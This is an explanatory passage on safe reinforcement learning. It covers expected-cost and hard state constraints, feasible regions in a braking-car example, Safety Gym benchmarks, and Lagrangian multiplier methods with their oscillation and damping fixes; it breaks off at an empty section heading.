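# Constrained policy optimisation and feasible policy iteration in safe reinforcement learning

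## Safety limits in reinforcement learning: averages over an episode and limits at every step

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the controlled system must respect, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle or a maximum speed. Researchers have built two broad kinds of method for this. Constrained optimisation methods put the limits into the optimisation problem, usually as limits on an average over many runs, and either penalise violations or restrict how each update may change the controller. Feasible policy iteration, a newer approach from Tsinghua University, requires the controller to respect the limits at every step. It identifies the states from which the controller can stay within the limits indefinitely, and improves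 the controller differently inside and outside that region.

### States, policies and values

At each time step t the system is in a state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed. The controller chooses an action u, the system moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward r(x, u). A policy π is the rule that chooses the action in each state. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is called a Markov decision process. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point.

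Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, and the value function V^π(x) is the discounted sum of all rewards that policy π collects from state x (the expected sum, if chance plays a part). The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state:

V^π(x) = r(x, π(x)) + γ V^π(x′), where x′ is the state that follows x.

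Policy iteration, the classical way to find the best policy, alternates two steps. Policy evaluation computes V^π for the current policy. Policy improvement then assigns each state the action with the largest r(x, u) + γ V^π(x′). With finitely many states, no round lowers the value of any state, and the process ends at an optimal policy. A robot has too many states for a table of values, so practical algorithms use neural networks. In actor-critic learning, one network, the critic, estimates the value function, while a second, the actor, represents the policy. Training adjusts both networks using sampled experience.

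### Why a penalty in the reward is awkward

Suppose the limit takes the form h(x) ≤ 0, and a cost c(x) equals 1 in any state that breaks it and 0 elsewhere. A designer can penalise unsafe states by training on r − wc, where r is the reward and w is a fixed weight, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised two objections to this method. First, the designer cannot tell before training which weight corresponds to the level of safety she wants. Too small a weight produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight may stop the agent from learning anything. Second, a weight that produces a safe final policy does not ensure that the agent stays within its limits during training.

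A toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) strengthens the first objection. The agent can choose "left" any number of times, each time gaining one unit of reward and incurring one unit of damage. Choosing "right" ends the episode. With a penalty of w per unit of damage, each "left" is worth 1 − w. If w is below 1, the best policy always goes left. If w is above 1, it never does, and if w is exactly 1, all policies are equally good. No value of w makes stopping after five units of damage the single best policy.

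The usual alternative keeps reward and cost apart. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, has this form:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r(x_t, u_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(x_t)] ≤ b.

Here E is the average over episodes and b is the budget. The designer states the budget in the same units as the cost, so nobody has to guess how much reward to subtract for each collision. A threshold also fits the way engineers think about safety requirements. Ray and colleagues argue that once a system meets the requirement, reducing the cost further does not make it meaningfully safer.

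Critics reply that a CMDP only moves the difficulty to the cost function, which somebody must still write and may get wrong. Ray and colleagues accept that risk, but argue that people can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" would transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. That is a plausible case for separating the two signals, but every guarantee these methods offer still assumes that c and h are correct.

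### What an average budget permits

The toy problem also shows that a limit on average damage still allows much more damage in some episodes. With a budget of five units of expected damage, one optimal policy chooses "left" with probability 5/6 each time, and so goes left five times on average. Under this policy, one episode in six has no damage, about a third have more than five units, and about 16% have ten or more. A policy that goes left exactly five times earns the same average reward and never exceeds five units, but both policies are optimal in the CMDP.

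Other kinds of limit are stricter. The table leaves out discounting, and δ stands for a small probability.

| Limit | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average of Σc over episodes ≤ b | many violations in a few episodes |
| Probability | Σc > 0 in at most a fraction δ of episodes | any number of violations in that fraction |
| Almost-sure budget | Σc ≤ b with probability 1 | up to b violations in every episode |
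| Hard state constraint | h(x) ≤ 0 at every step | no violations |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the almost-sure budget as a separate problem, stricter than the CMDP. Most CMDP algorithms work with cumulative cost, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so the top row of the table describes most of the field.

With a suitable cost function, a limit on the average cost also limits the probability of a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers episodes of T + 1 steps, assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total cost to be at most zero. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. Every episode with a violation contains at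 least one unsafe step, so the probability of such an episode is also at most δ. A policy can meet the probability limit without meeting the cost limit. If it fails in 1% of episodes and spends 100 steps in an unsafe state each time, it meets a 1% probability limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, a hundred times the 0.01 that the cost limit allows.

Discounting weakens a budget further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the discounted total, so a policy can commit many late violations while adding little to that total. The top and bottom rows of the table are equivalent only when b = 0. The cost is never negative, so its expectation can be zero only if violations have probability zero.

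### Safe now and safe for ever

From some states, no policy can satisfy a hard state constraint. A braking car is a simple example. Its state x consists of the gap g to an obstacle and the speed v, which is a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, staying within that range, and the gap then shrinks by the new speed. A negative gap means a collision, so the constraint function is h(x) = −g.

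A driver who brakes at every step from speed v covers v−1, then v−2, and so on down to 0. These distances add up to v(v−1)/2. No other choice of actions leaves a larger gap at any step, because after k steps the speed cannot have fallen below v−k. The car can therefore avoid a collision for ever exactly when

g ≥ v(v−1)/2.

| Speed v | Smallest gap that avoids a collision | Gaps with no collision yet, but one to come |
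|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0, 1, 2 |

In the state (g=2, v=3), the gap is positive and the limit holds. Braking leads to (0, 2), where the limit still holds, but braking again leads to a gap of −1, so the collision was certain two steps before it happened. From (3, 3), the car can stop safely, passing through (1, 2) and (0, 1) to (0, 0), but only if the driver brakes at once. Holding speed 3 for a single step leads to (0, 3), where a collision is unavoidable.

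In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) call a state feasible if some policy can satisfy h(x) ≤ 0 forever from that state. The set of all feasible states is the maximum feasible region. A safe state only has to satisfy the limit now. By these definitions, (2, 3) is safe but infeasible. Each policy also has its own feasible region, the set of states from which that policy never violates the limit.

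A policy's feasible region can be smaller than the maximum feasible region. Suppose a late-braking policy holds its speed while the gap exceeds 2 and brakes from then on. It never collides at speeds 0 and 1, and at speed 2 it needs a gap of at least 1. At speed 3 it always brakes too late, however large the initial gap, so its feasible region contains no state at that speed. A policy that brakes at every step has the maximum feasible region but makes no progress. Yang and colleagues therefore look first for the largest feasible region, and then for the highest value among the policies that achieve it.

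Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) use a continuous version of the same problem in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, with braking limited to 5 m/s², so a car at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop. They object to expected cost because it averages over starting states as well as random outcomes. Any particular state may therefore be unsafe as long as others make up for it, and nobody can tell which states are unsafe.

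The small car example shows that a limit on average cost does not distinguish avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. Suppose an episode ends at the first collision and the budget is 0.1 collisions per episode. One driver always brakes, but a tenth of her episodes begin at (2, 3), where braking cannot prevent a collision, and the rest begin at (3, 3), where it can. A second driver always begins at (3, 3) and fails to brake in a tenth of his episodes. Both drivers have an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and meet the budget, although only the second driver could have avoided his collisions.

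Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, argue that expected cost does not directly show whether the current action is pushing the system towards a state from which it cannot recover. The cost signal also becomes sparse as violations become rare, which leaves the agent with less to learn from.

A formula determines which states are feasible for the car, but few real systems have such a formula. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which a computer can check with a formula, from implicit ones, which an algorithm must learn a function to check. The limit h(x) ≤ 0 is usually explicit, while long-term feasibility is usually implicit. Feasible policy iteration therefore learns a feasibility function, which is zero or less inside a policy's feasible region and positive everywhere else.

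### Why training and deployment need separate guarantees

A limit on the final policy does not restrict the policies that came before it. The plain CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but not how an agent should stay among them while it explores. This hardly matters in a simulator, but on a physical robot each violation during training causes real damage. OpenAI's release note *Safety Gym* (2019) accordingly set the goal of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Ray and colleagues add that standard methods that neither model the system nor store past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies formulations in which the limit must hold with probability one even during training.

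A training record without collisions also doesn't establish that the finished controller is safe. Suppose an engineer trains the late-braking policy only from feasible states with speeds up to 2. The policy never accelerates, so it never reaches speed 3, and no collisions occur during training. It will crash when a customer starts it at speed 3. A guarantee about deployment therefore has to cover every state in which someone may switch the controller on, whereas a guarantee about training has to cover every policy the agent tries while learning.

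### The standard tests

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, so that researchers could compare algorithms on the same problems. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes it as one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field. Its three robots are Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each can attempt three tasks. In Goal the robot travels to a series of target positions, in Button it presses the highlighted button, and in Push it moves a box to a target.

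The robot should avoid hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Every combination of robot and task comes at three levels of clutter. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is used for debugging, and the other two levels provide 18 environments with constraints. The software generates a new layout at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route.

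The cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. In the original experiments, an episode lasted 1,000 steps and the budget for the expected, undiscounted total cost was 25. Ray and colleagues left the choice of budget to the user, but 25 became the convention. This budget allows unsafe interactions in an average of 2.5% of steps, so an agent that has them in 20 steps of every episode still satisfies the constraint.

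"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposed three measurements: the average reward of the final policy, its average cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Any agent over the cost limit ranks below every agent within it. The cost rate is useful because it counts every violation during training, including those of policies that the researcher later discards. However, as the paper acknowledges, a run with wild swings in cost can score the same as a steady one. The limit is also lenient when applied to the cost rate. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that exactly met the limit of 0.025 would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

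*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the earlier software, which depended on a physics interface unsupported since 2021, and widened the range of tests. It adds a racing car and an ant-like robot, tasks with several agents, tasks with only camera input, and a pair of robotic hands whose finger joints must stay within set angles. It also adds velocity tasks, which reward faster running but limit the speed. Its companion library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms. The budget in its published comparisons is again 25.

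*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Peking University, is a toolbox that implements dozens of algorithms behind a common interface, including some that learn from stored data and some that first learn a model of the system. An adapter layer lets users switch from the expected-cost CMDP to other formulations, including one designed to keep the cost within budget with probability one. The experiments use a target cost of 25.

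In their results, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, averaged a cost of 58 per episode on the easier Goal task with the Car robot and 374 on the corresponding Button task. Meeting the same budget of 25 therefore requires cutting cost by a little more than half on the Goal task and by a factor of fifteen on the Button task.

On that Goal task, the version of PPO that penalises violations with a multiplier had an average cost of 21.72, within the budget of 25, but the standard deviation was 32.06. If every measured cost had been between 0 and 25, the standard deviation with that mean could have been at most about 9, so some of the measurements were well over the limit.

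## The Lagrangian method: one multiplier that prices violations

The version of PPO that penalises violations with a multiplier is a Lagrangian method. It subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward, as a designer does when training on r − wc, but it adjusts the weight during training. This weight, the multiplier λ, rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy is under it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation.

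### From a budget to a price

Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy and J_c(π) for its expected discounted cost, which a CMDP limits to b. The Lagrangian combines the two:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term λb does not depend on the policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Let d(λ) be the maximum of L over all policies. A policy within budget has J_c(π) − b ≤ 0, so its L is at least as large as its reward. For every λ, d(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best reward available within the budget. The dual problem is to find the optimal multiplier λ*, which gives the lowest such bound.

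The dual problem is easy in one respect. For each policy, L is a straight line in λ with slope b − J_c(π), and d(λ) is the highest of these lines at each point, so d is convex however complicated the system is. An algorithm can find its minimum by stepping downhill:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − b)),

where π is the best policy at the current λ and η is the step size. This update is dual ascent. (The name comes from writing the CMDP as a minimisation, in which case the same step goes uphill.)

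### One training cycle

A practical algorithm doesn't have access to the exact J_c or the best policy for a given λ, so it estimates J_c from samples and improves the policy a little at a time. Each cycle has four steps.

1. The current policy acts for a set number of steps, and the program records every state, action, reward and cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used 20,000 steps per cycle.
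2. Two critics turn the record into advantages. The reward advantage A_r(x, u) is the expected reward from taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards, minus V(x). The other critic estimates the cost value function (CVF), the discounted sum of future costs from a state, and gives a cost advantage A_c(x, u) in the same way.
3. The actor makes an action more likely if A_r − λA_c is positive and less likely if it is negative.
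4. Dual ascent updates λ, with the average cost of the recorded episodes standing in for J_c.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5. The weighted difference, 2 − 0.5λ, is 1.5 at λ = 1 and −1 at λ = 6, so the same data can move the policy toward the action or away from it, depending on λ.

Each new λ is computed from the cost of the policy at the start of the cycle, so the multiplier always lags behind the policy. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) call this dual lag and blame it for unsafe behaviour while λ is too small and excessive caution once it has grown too large. Convergence proofs usually avoid the problem by assuming that λ changes much more slowly than the policy. Spoor and colleagues credit Vivek Borkar with showing in 2005 that dual ascent reaches λ* under this assumption.

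The best-known algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the two advantages. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, trains a single critic on the penalised reward r − λc, so the critic has to relearn its estimates whenever λ changes. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the Safety Gym baselines, keeps separate critics for reward and cost and only has to reweight their estimates. It passes the weighted difference of the advantages to PPO, which removes any incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band. Spoor and colleagues set that band at 0.8 to 1.2.

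SAC-Lagrangian applies the same idea to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past experience and reuses it. Its critics estimate the long-run reward Q_r(x, u) and cost Q_c(x, u) of taking action u in state x. Its actor minimises the average of −Q_r + λQ_c over stored states, which is the loss *SGPC* (2026) gives for this family. Reusing experience reduces the need for new data, but the stored states come from earlier policies. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch with the current policy adds bias and noise to the cost estimates, which makes λ oscillate.

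### The zero-duality-gap theorem

A multiplier can replace the cost limit b only if the lowest upper bound, d(λ*), equals the best reward achievable within that limit. The difference between the two is the duality gap. Convex problems usually have no gap, but a CMDP is not convex in the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below b. The second condition is called strict feasibility, or Slater's condition.

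The proof depends on how the best achievable reward, P(b), grows with the budget b. Suppose P is concave, so that each additional unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. Then some line touches the graph of P at the actual budget b and lies on or above it everywhere else. Its slope is λ*. Over all cost levels c, P(c) − λ*(c − b) is therefore largest at c = b, where it equals P(b), so d(λ*) = P(b).

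To show that P is concave, Paternain and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

ρ(x, u) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(x_t = x, u_t = u).

Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in ρ, and the set of all possible ρ is convex. So for any two policies, there is a single policy whose ρ lies any given fraction of the way between theirs, and its expected reward and cost lie the same fraction of the way. Every point on the line segment between two points on the curve is therefore achievable, so the curve cannot dip below that segment.

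Strict feasibility rules out a curve that starts vertically. If P(b) were √b, its slope at b = 0 would be infinite, and no finite multiplier would be large enough. A budget of zero, which is equivalent to a hard state constraint, always fails strict feasibility because no policy can have a cost below zero.

The theorem covers policies that can assign any probabilities to actions. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap instead. If a network can match every policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the loss is at most

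(B_r + λB_c) ε/(1 − γ),

where B_r and B_c are the largest reward and cost in a single step and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound equals B_r + λB_c, or one step's worth of reward and of priced cost. But they concede that the networks in common use generally do not qualify, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. A network that outputs a bell-shaped distribution of steering angles cannot steer sharply left a quarter of the time and sharply right otherwise.

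Their experiment shows both sources of error. An agent on a grid must reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges, and the constraint requires it to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when the program found the exact best path for each λ. It shrank more slowly when the program took a single policy-gradient step per update. Coarser policies, which had to treat blocks of neighbouring squares alike, left larger gaps, and the coarsest could not learn the task.

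The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies the case where the designer knows only a range for these probabilities and wants a policy that satisfies the constraint in the worst case. It gives a small example with a positive duality gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single set of probabilities. So for a robot with uncertain dynamics, even the optimal multiplier may not make the Lagrangian problem equivalent to the constrained one.

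Paternain and colleagues also show that dual ascent from λ₀ needs at most (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηε) updates to bring d(λ) within ε of its target, apart from an error that grows with η and with any failure to find the best policy for each λ. This result bounds only the value d(λ) and does not determine how the policy at that λ behaves.

### Two routes and a price that never settles

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. The fast route earns 10 and costs 1, the slow route earns 4 and costs 0, and the budget is 0.25. A policy that takes the fast route with probability p earns 4 + 6p on average and has an expected cost of p. The best policy within budget has p = 0.25 and earns 5.5. The Lagrangian is

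L(p, λ) = 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.25) = 4 + 0.25λ + (6 − λ)p.

If λ is below 6, the best response is always to take the fast route, so d(λ) = 10 − 0.75λ. If λ is above 6, the best response is always to take the slow route, so d(λ) = 4 + 0.25λ. The two lines meet at λ* = 6, where d(λ*) = 5.5. The gap is zero, as the theorem requires, and λ* is also the increase in optimal reward per extra unit of budget.

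At the correct multiplier, λ = 6, however, p drops out of the Lagrangian. Every policy then scores 5.5, including the one that always takes the fast route and uses four times the budget, so the multiplier alone does not identify the correct policy.

Dual ascent with a best-response policy therefore never settles. With η = 0.4, a fast run raises λ by 0.3 and a slow run lowers it by 0.1:

| Run | λ before | Best response | Reward | Cost | λ after |
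|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95 | fast | 10 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 6.25 | slow | 4 | 0 | 6.15 |
| 3 | 6.15 | slow | 4 | 0 | 6.05 |
| 4 | 6.05 | slow | 4 | 0 | 5.95 |

The cycle then repeats, with one fast run for every three slow ones. The average reward is 5.5 and the average cost is 0.25, which are the optimal values, but no single policy in the cycle is the optimal mixture. An engineer who stops training at a random point and keeps the last iterate has a one-in-four chance of deploying the policy that always takes the fast route. Otherwise she deploys the policy that always takes the slow route, which has a reward of 4.

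She could instead save every policy and deploy one that tested within budget. In this example she would deploy the slow policy, earning 1.5 units less reward. If cost measurements are noisy, picking the best of many saved policies also favours those with lucky measurements, so she would need to check her choice on new test episodes.

The constraint is violated more at the start of training than during the later cycle. If λ begins at 0, the first 20 runs all take the fast route and incur a total of 20 units of cost against a budget of 5, an excess of 15. As long as λ stays above zero, the total excess cost so far equals the rise in λ divided by η. Because λ stays near 6, later runs never make up the initial excess. A step size ten times smaller would narrow the swings in λ, but it would extend the initial phase to 200 fast runs and raise the excess to 150.

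*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a problem with three rooms. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much time as possible in the remaining one. The optimal policy chooses by a fair coin toss at every step. If both multipliers are below 1, the best response never lingers in the two required rooms. If either multiplier is above 1, the agent stays for ever in the room with the larger one. If both equal 1, every policy is a best response.

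Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the set of best responses at λ* contains every optimal policy of the CMDP but may also contain bad policies. They expect this to be common. An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while a CMDP often needs one that does. When it does, the set must contain both kinds of policy.

Replacing the best response with small gradient steps does not remove the cycle. In the three-room experiment with gradient steps, one multiplier crossed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. During those 8,000 rollouts, the constraint deficit kept growing while the agent relearned its response to the new multiplier value.

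### Running the multiplier after training

If the average over cycles is optimal, the engineer can deploy it by storing every policy from training and drawing one at random at the start of each episode. In the two-route example, this gives exactly the right mixture. With neural networks, it requires storing a long sequence of networks, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider impractical. Averaging the networks' parameters into a single network would avoid this storage, but it does not average their behaviour.

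They propose feeding the multiplier λ to the policy as an additional input. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of state and λ and learns a good response to each. Dual ascent continues after deployment, as the controller measures its costs, updates λ and changes its behaviour accordingly. In the two-route example, this controller would keep taking one fast run for every three slow ones.

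They prove that if the constraints are strictly feasible, the signals are bounded and the measurements are unbiased, the long-run average meets every constraint with probability 1. The average reward is then within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible gap between a single step's signal and its target. For the two routes with η = 0.4, B is 0.75, so the shortfall in average reward is at most about 0.11. In a simulation where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four monitored regions, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

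The method suits requirements about shares of time, such as those in patrolling or energy use. It is a poor fit for collisions because the multiplier rises only after the cost has occurred, and the guarantee allows any number of violations as long as later behaviour balances them.

### Making the last iterate converge

Other researchers change the optimisation problem so that the policy itself converges, not just the average of the policies produced during training. One of the algorithms in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei, Zhang and Ribeiro, 2023) rewards the policy for randomising and adds a quadratic term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. Ding and colleagues proved that its policies converge to an optimal constrained policy.

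The two routes show how this works. Give the policy a bonus of τ times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Its best response is then no longer a jump from one route to the other at λ = 6, but a smooth curve:

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 6)/τ)).

The quadratic term changes the multiplier update to λ ← λ + η(p − 0.25 − τλ), which stops moving when p = 0.25 + τλ. With τ = 0.01 and a small enough step size, the process settles on a single stable policy with λ ≈ 6.01 and p ≈ 0.31, about a quarter over the budget. A smaller τ brings p closer to 0.25 but requires smaller steps. The designer can instead train with a budget of 0.19, which moves the resting point to about 0.25.

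Earlier guarantees for primal-dual algorithms let rounds under budget cancel rounds over it when adding up violations during learning. By that measure, the repeating cycle in the table has a total violation of zero. If only the overspending counts, the total grows by 0.75 units every four runs. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller et al., 2024) gives a regularised algorithm whose total overspending, without cancellation, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round tends to zero. The proof applies only to problems with finitely many states and still permits violations early on.

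### Damping the oscillation

Most practical remedies leave the CMDP alone and change how λ responds. Suppose the robot's policy moves gradually, with p changing at the rate a(6 − λ) and λ at the rate η(p − 0.25). Combining the two gives

d²p/dt² = −aη(p − 0.25),

the equation of a spring without friction. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, it swings around 0.25 for ever. Now let the policy respond to λ + K(p − 0.25) instead of λ, so that the price rises at once when the cost does. The equation gains a term −aK dp/dt, which acts as friction, and the swings die away.

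Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, took this idea from control engineering. A PID controller responds to the present error (P), its running total (I) and its rate of change (D). Ordinary dual ascent uses only the running total. Their multiplier is

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D),

where e is the latest cost minus the budget, I is the sum of past values of e (never below zero), and D is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term supplies the friction, and the derivative term raises the price while costs are climbing, even before they exceed the budget. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time and less sensitivity to tuning.

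Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and ordinary dual ascent, even after considerable tuning. On the Car Goal task, PID control had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, PID control could reduce oscillation, but only with careful tuning, and it did not consistently beat dual ascent. Their larger comparison used a single setting with K_D = 0, so it did not test the derivative term.

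*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates the total disturbance acting on the cost and compensates for it. PID and ordinary dual ascent are special cases of the new update. The paper's evidence that this reduces oscillation comes entirely from simulation.

The augmented Lagrangian, an older tool from optimisation, builds the friction into the objective:

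L_A(π, λ) = J_r(π) − ([max(0, λ + ρ(J_c(π) − b))]² − λ²)/(2ρ), with ρ > 0.

For the two routes at λ = 6, this simplifies to 5.5 − (ρ/2)(p − 0.25)² near the optimum, so the policies no longer tie and p = 0.25 is the only maximum. With ρ = 4 and dual steps of the same size, starting from λ = 0, the best response is p = 1 at λ = 0 and λ = 3, then p = 0.25 at λ = 6, where it stays. Real tasks are much harder to optimise because cost is a complicated function of a network's parameters and the algorithm has only noisy estimates of J_c.

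The order of averaging and squaring matters. Cheng and colleagues apply the quadratic term to the cost value of each individual action, in an algorithm that generates actions with a diffusion model. They state that this leaves the optimal policy's distribution unchanged. But by their formula, an action's augmented score differs from its ordinary score by (ρ/2)(Q_c − b)² whenever λ + ρ(Q_c − b) is positive. In the two-route example, the ordinary scores are equal at λ = 6, which permits the optimal mixture. With ρ = 4, the augmented scores are 5.375 for the slow route and 4.375 for the fast one, which favours the slow route. The smoother objective may stabilise training, but in this example it also changes the solution. Both versions use one λ for all states, whereas *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns multipliers that vary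 by state.

Belouadah and colleagues' CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimisation) adjusts its correction for a constraint violation to how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. Let g be the estimated cost minus the budget, and let ‖∇g‖ measure how strongly g responds to changes in the policy network's parameters. If g is positive, the smallest parameter change that would bring a linear estimate of the cost back to the budget has length g/‖∇g‖. With an excess of 10, the required step is 5 if ‖∇g‖ is 2, but only 0.5 if ‖∇g‖ is 20. A fixed penalty instead pushes harder where the gradient is steeper, so it is likely to overshoot.

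CSPO accordingly updates the policy with an effective multiplier

λ + α max(0, g)/(‖∇g‖² + a small constant),

where α between 0 and 1 sets how much of the excess each correction aims to remove. The cycle otherwise follows PPO-Lagrangian, with one additional gradient calculation. The correction vanishes within budget, and Belouadah and colleagues prove that the new problem has the same solutions to the standard optimality conditions as the original. They guarantee that a small step reduces the violation only when the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/α. Below that threshold the pull of the reward can still win, and the task of removing the remaining excess falls to λ.

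The comparison covers twelve algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the return for six of the tasks, with the cost in brackets. APPO is an augmented-Lagrangian version of PPO.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 3134 (24.3) | 3190 (25.3) | 2961 (24.5) | 3232 (24.5) |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 1841 (24.6) | 2798 (24.2) | 1771 (23.1) | 2008 (15.5) |
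| Hopper velocity | 607 (22.6) | 1579 (21.4) | 1230 (23.6) | 1692 (7.1) |
| Point Goal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.1 (24.3) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| Car Goal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 26.0 (25.0) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| Point Button | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 9.0 (25.2) | 10.2 (24.4) |

CSPO is the only one of the four methods that stays within budget on every task in the table, and it usually gets the highest reward of the methods within budget. On HalfCheetah, though, PID control got about 40% more reward within the same budget. PID did well on the velocity tasks and very badly on navigation, which supports Spoor and colleagues' view that it needs tuning for each task. CSPO was also tuned, with α set to 0.85 for velocity tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

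These figures also make all the algorithms look better than an average would, because they are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. A run that went far over budget may therefore not affect the reported cost. When Belouadah and colleagues counted how often each algorithm exceeded its budget during training, they also left out the first 30% of training, when λ is still adjusting.

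### How much depends on the multiplier

In the expanded 2026 edition of their study, Spoor and colleagues compared fixed values of λ with dual ascent and PID control, which adapt λ during training. They trained PPO with 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks and repeated each setting ten times. The full comparison took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each. They rescaled the gradients so that reward and cost carried equal weight at λ = 1 on every task.

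Even with that common scale, the best λ depended on the task and the cost limit, and results varied widely between runs with the same λ. On the Point robot's Circle task, the fixed λ that should have produced a cost of 25 produced an average of 4.75. No method was best in every case, and on Point Goal the fixed multiplier and both adaptive ones failed to meet a cost limit of 25.

Adaptive multipliers are still useful. In the first edition, which covered four tasks, dual ascent matched the best fixed λ on Circle and Goal and outperformed it on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute the better results to the way a changing λ alters the course of training. A search over 25 fixed values also takes 25 times as much compute as a single adaptive run.

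Their curves of return against cost help show when the two-route problem should arise. Where the curve bends, each slope occurs at only one point, so one multiplier corresponds to one level of cost. Where it is straight, as it is for the two routes, the same multiplier fits a range of costs and does not favour any of them. The slope changed markedly along the curve on some tasks and stayed nearly constant on another. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing algorithms at several cost limits for each task, since testing only at the usual limit of 25 covers one point on the curve.

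### Language models

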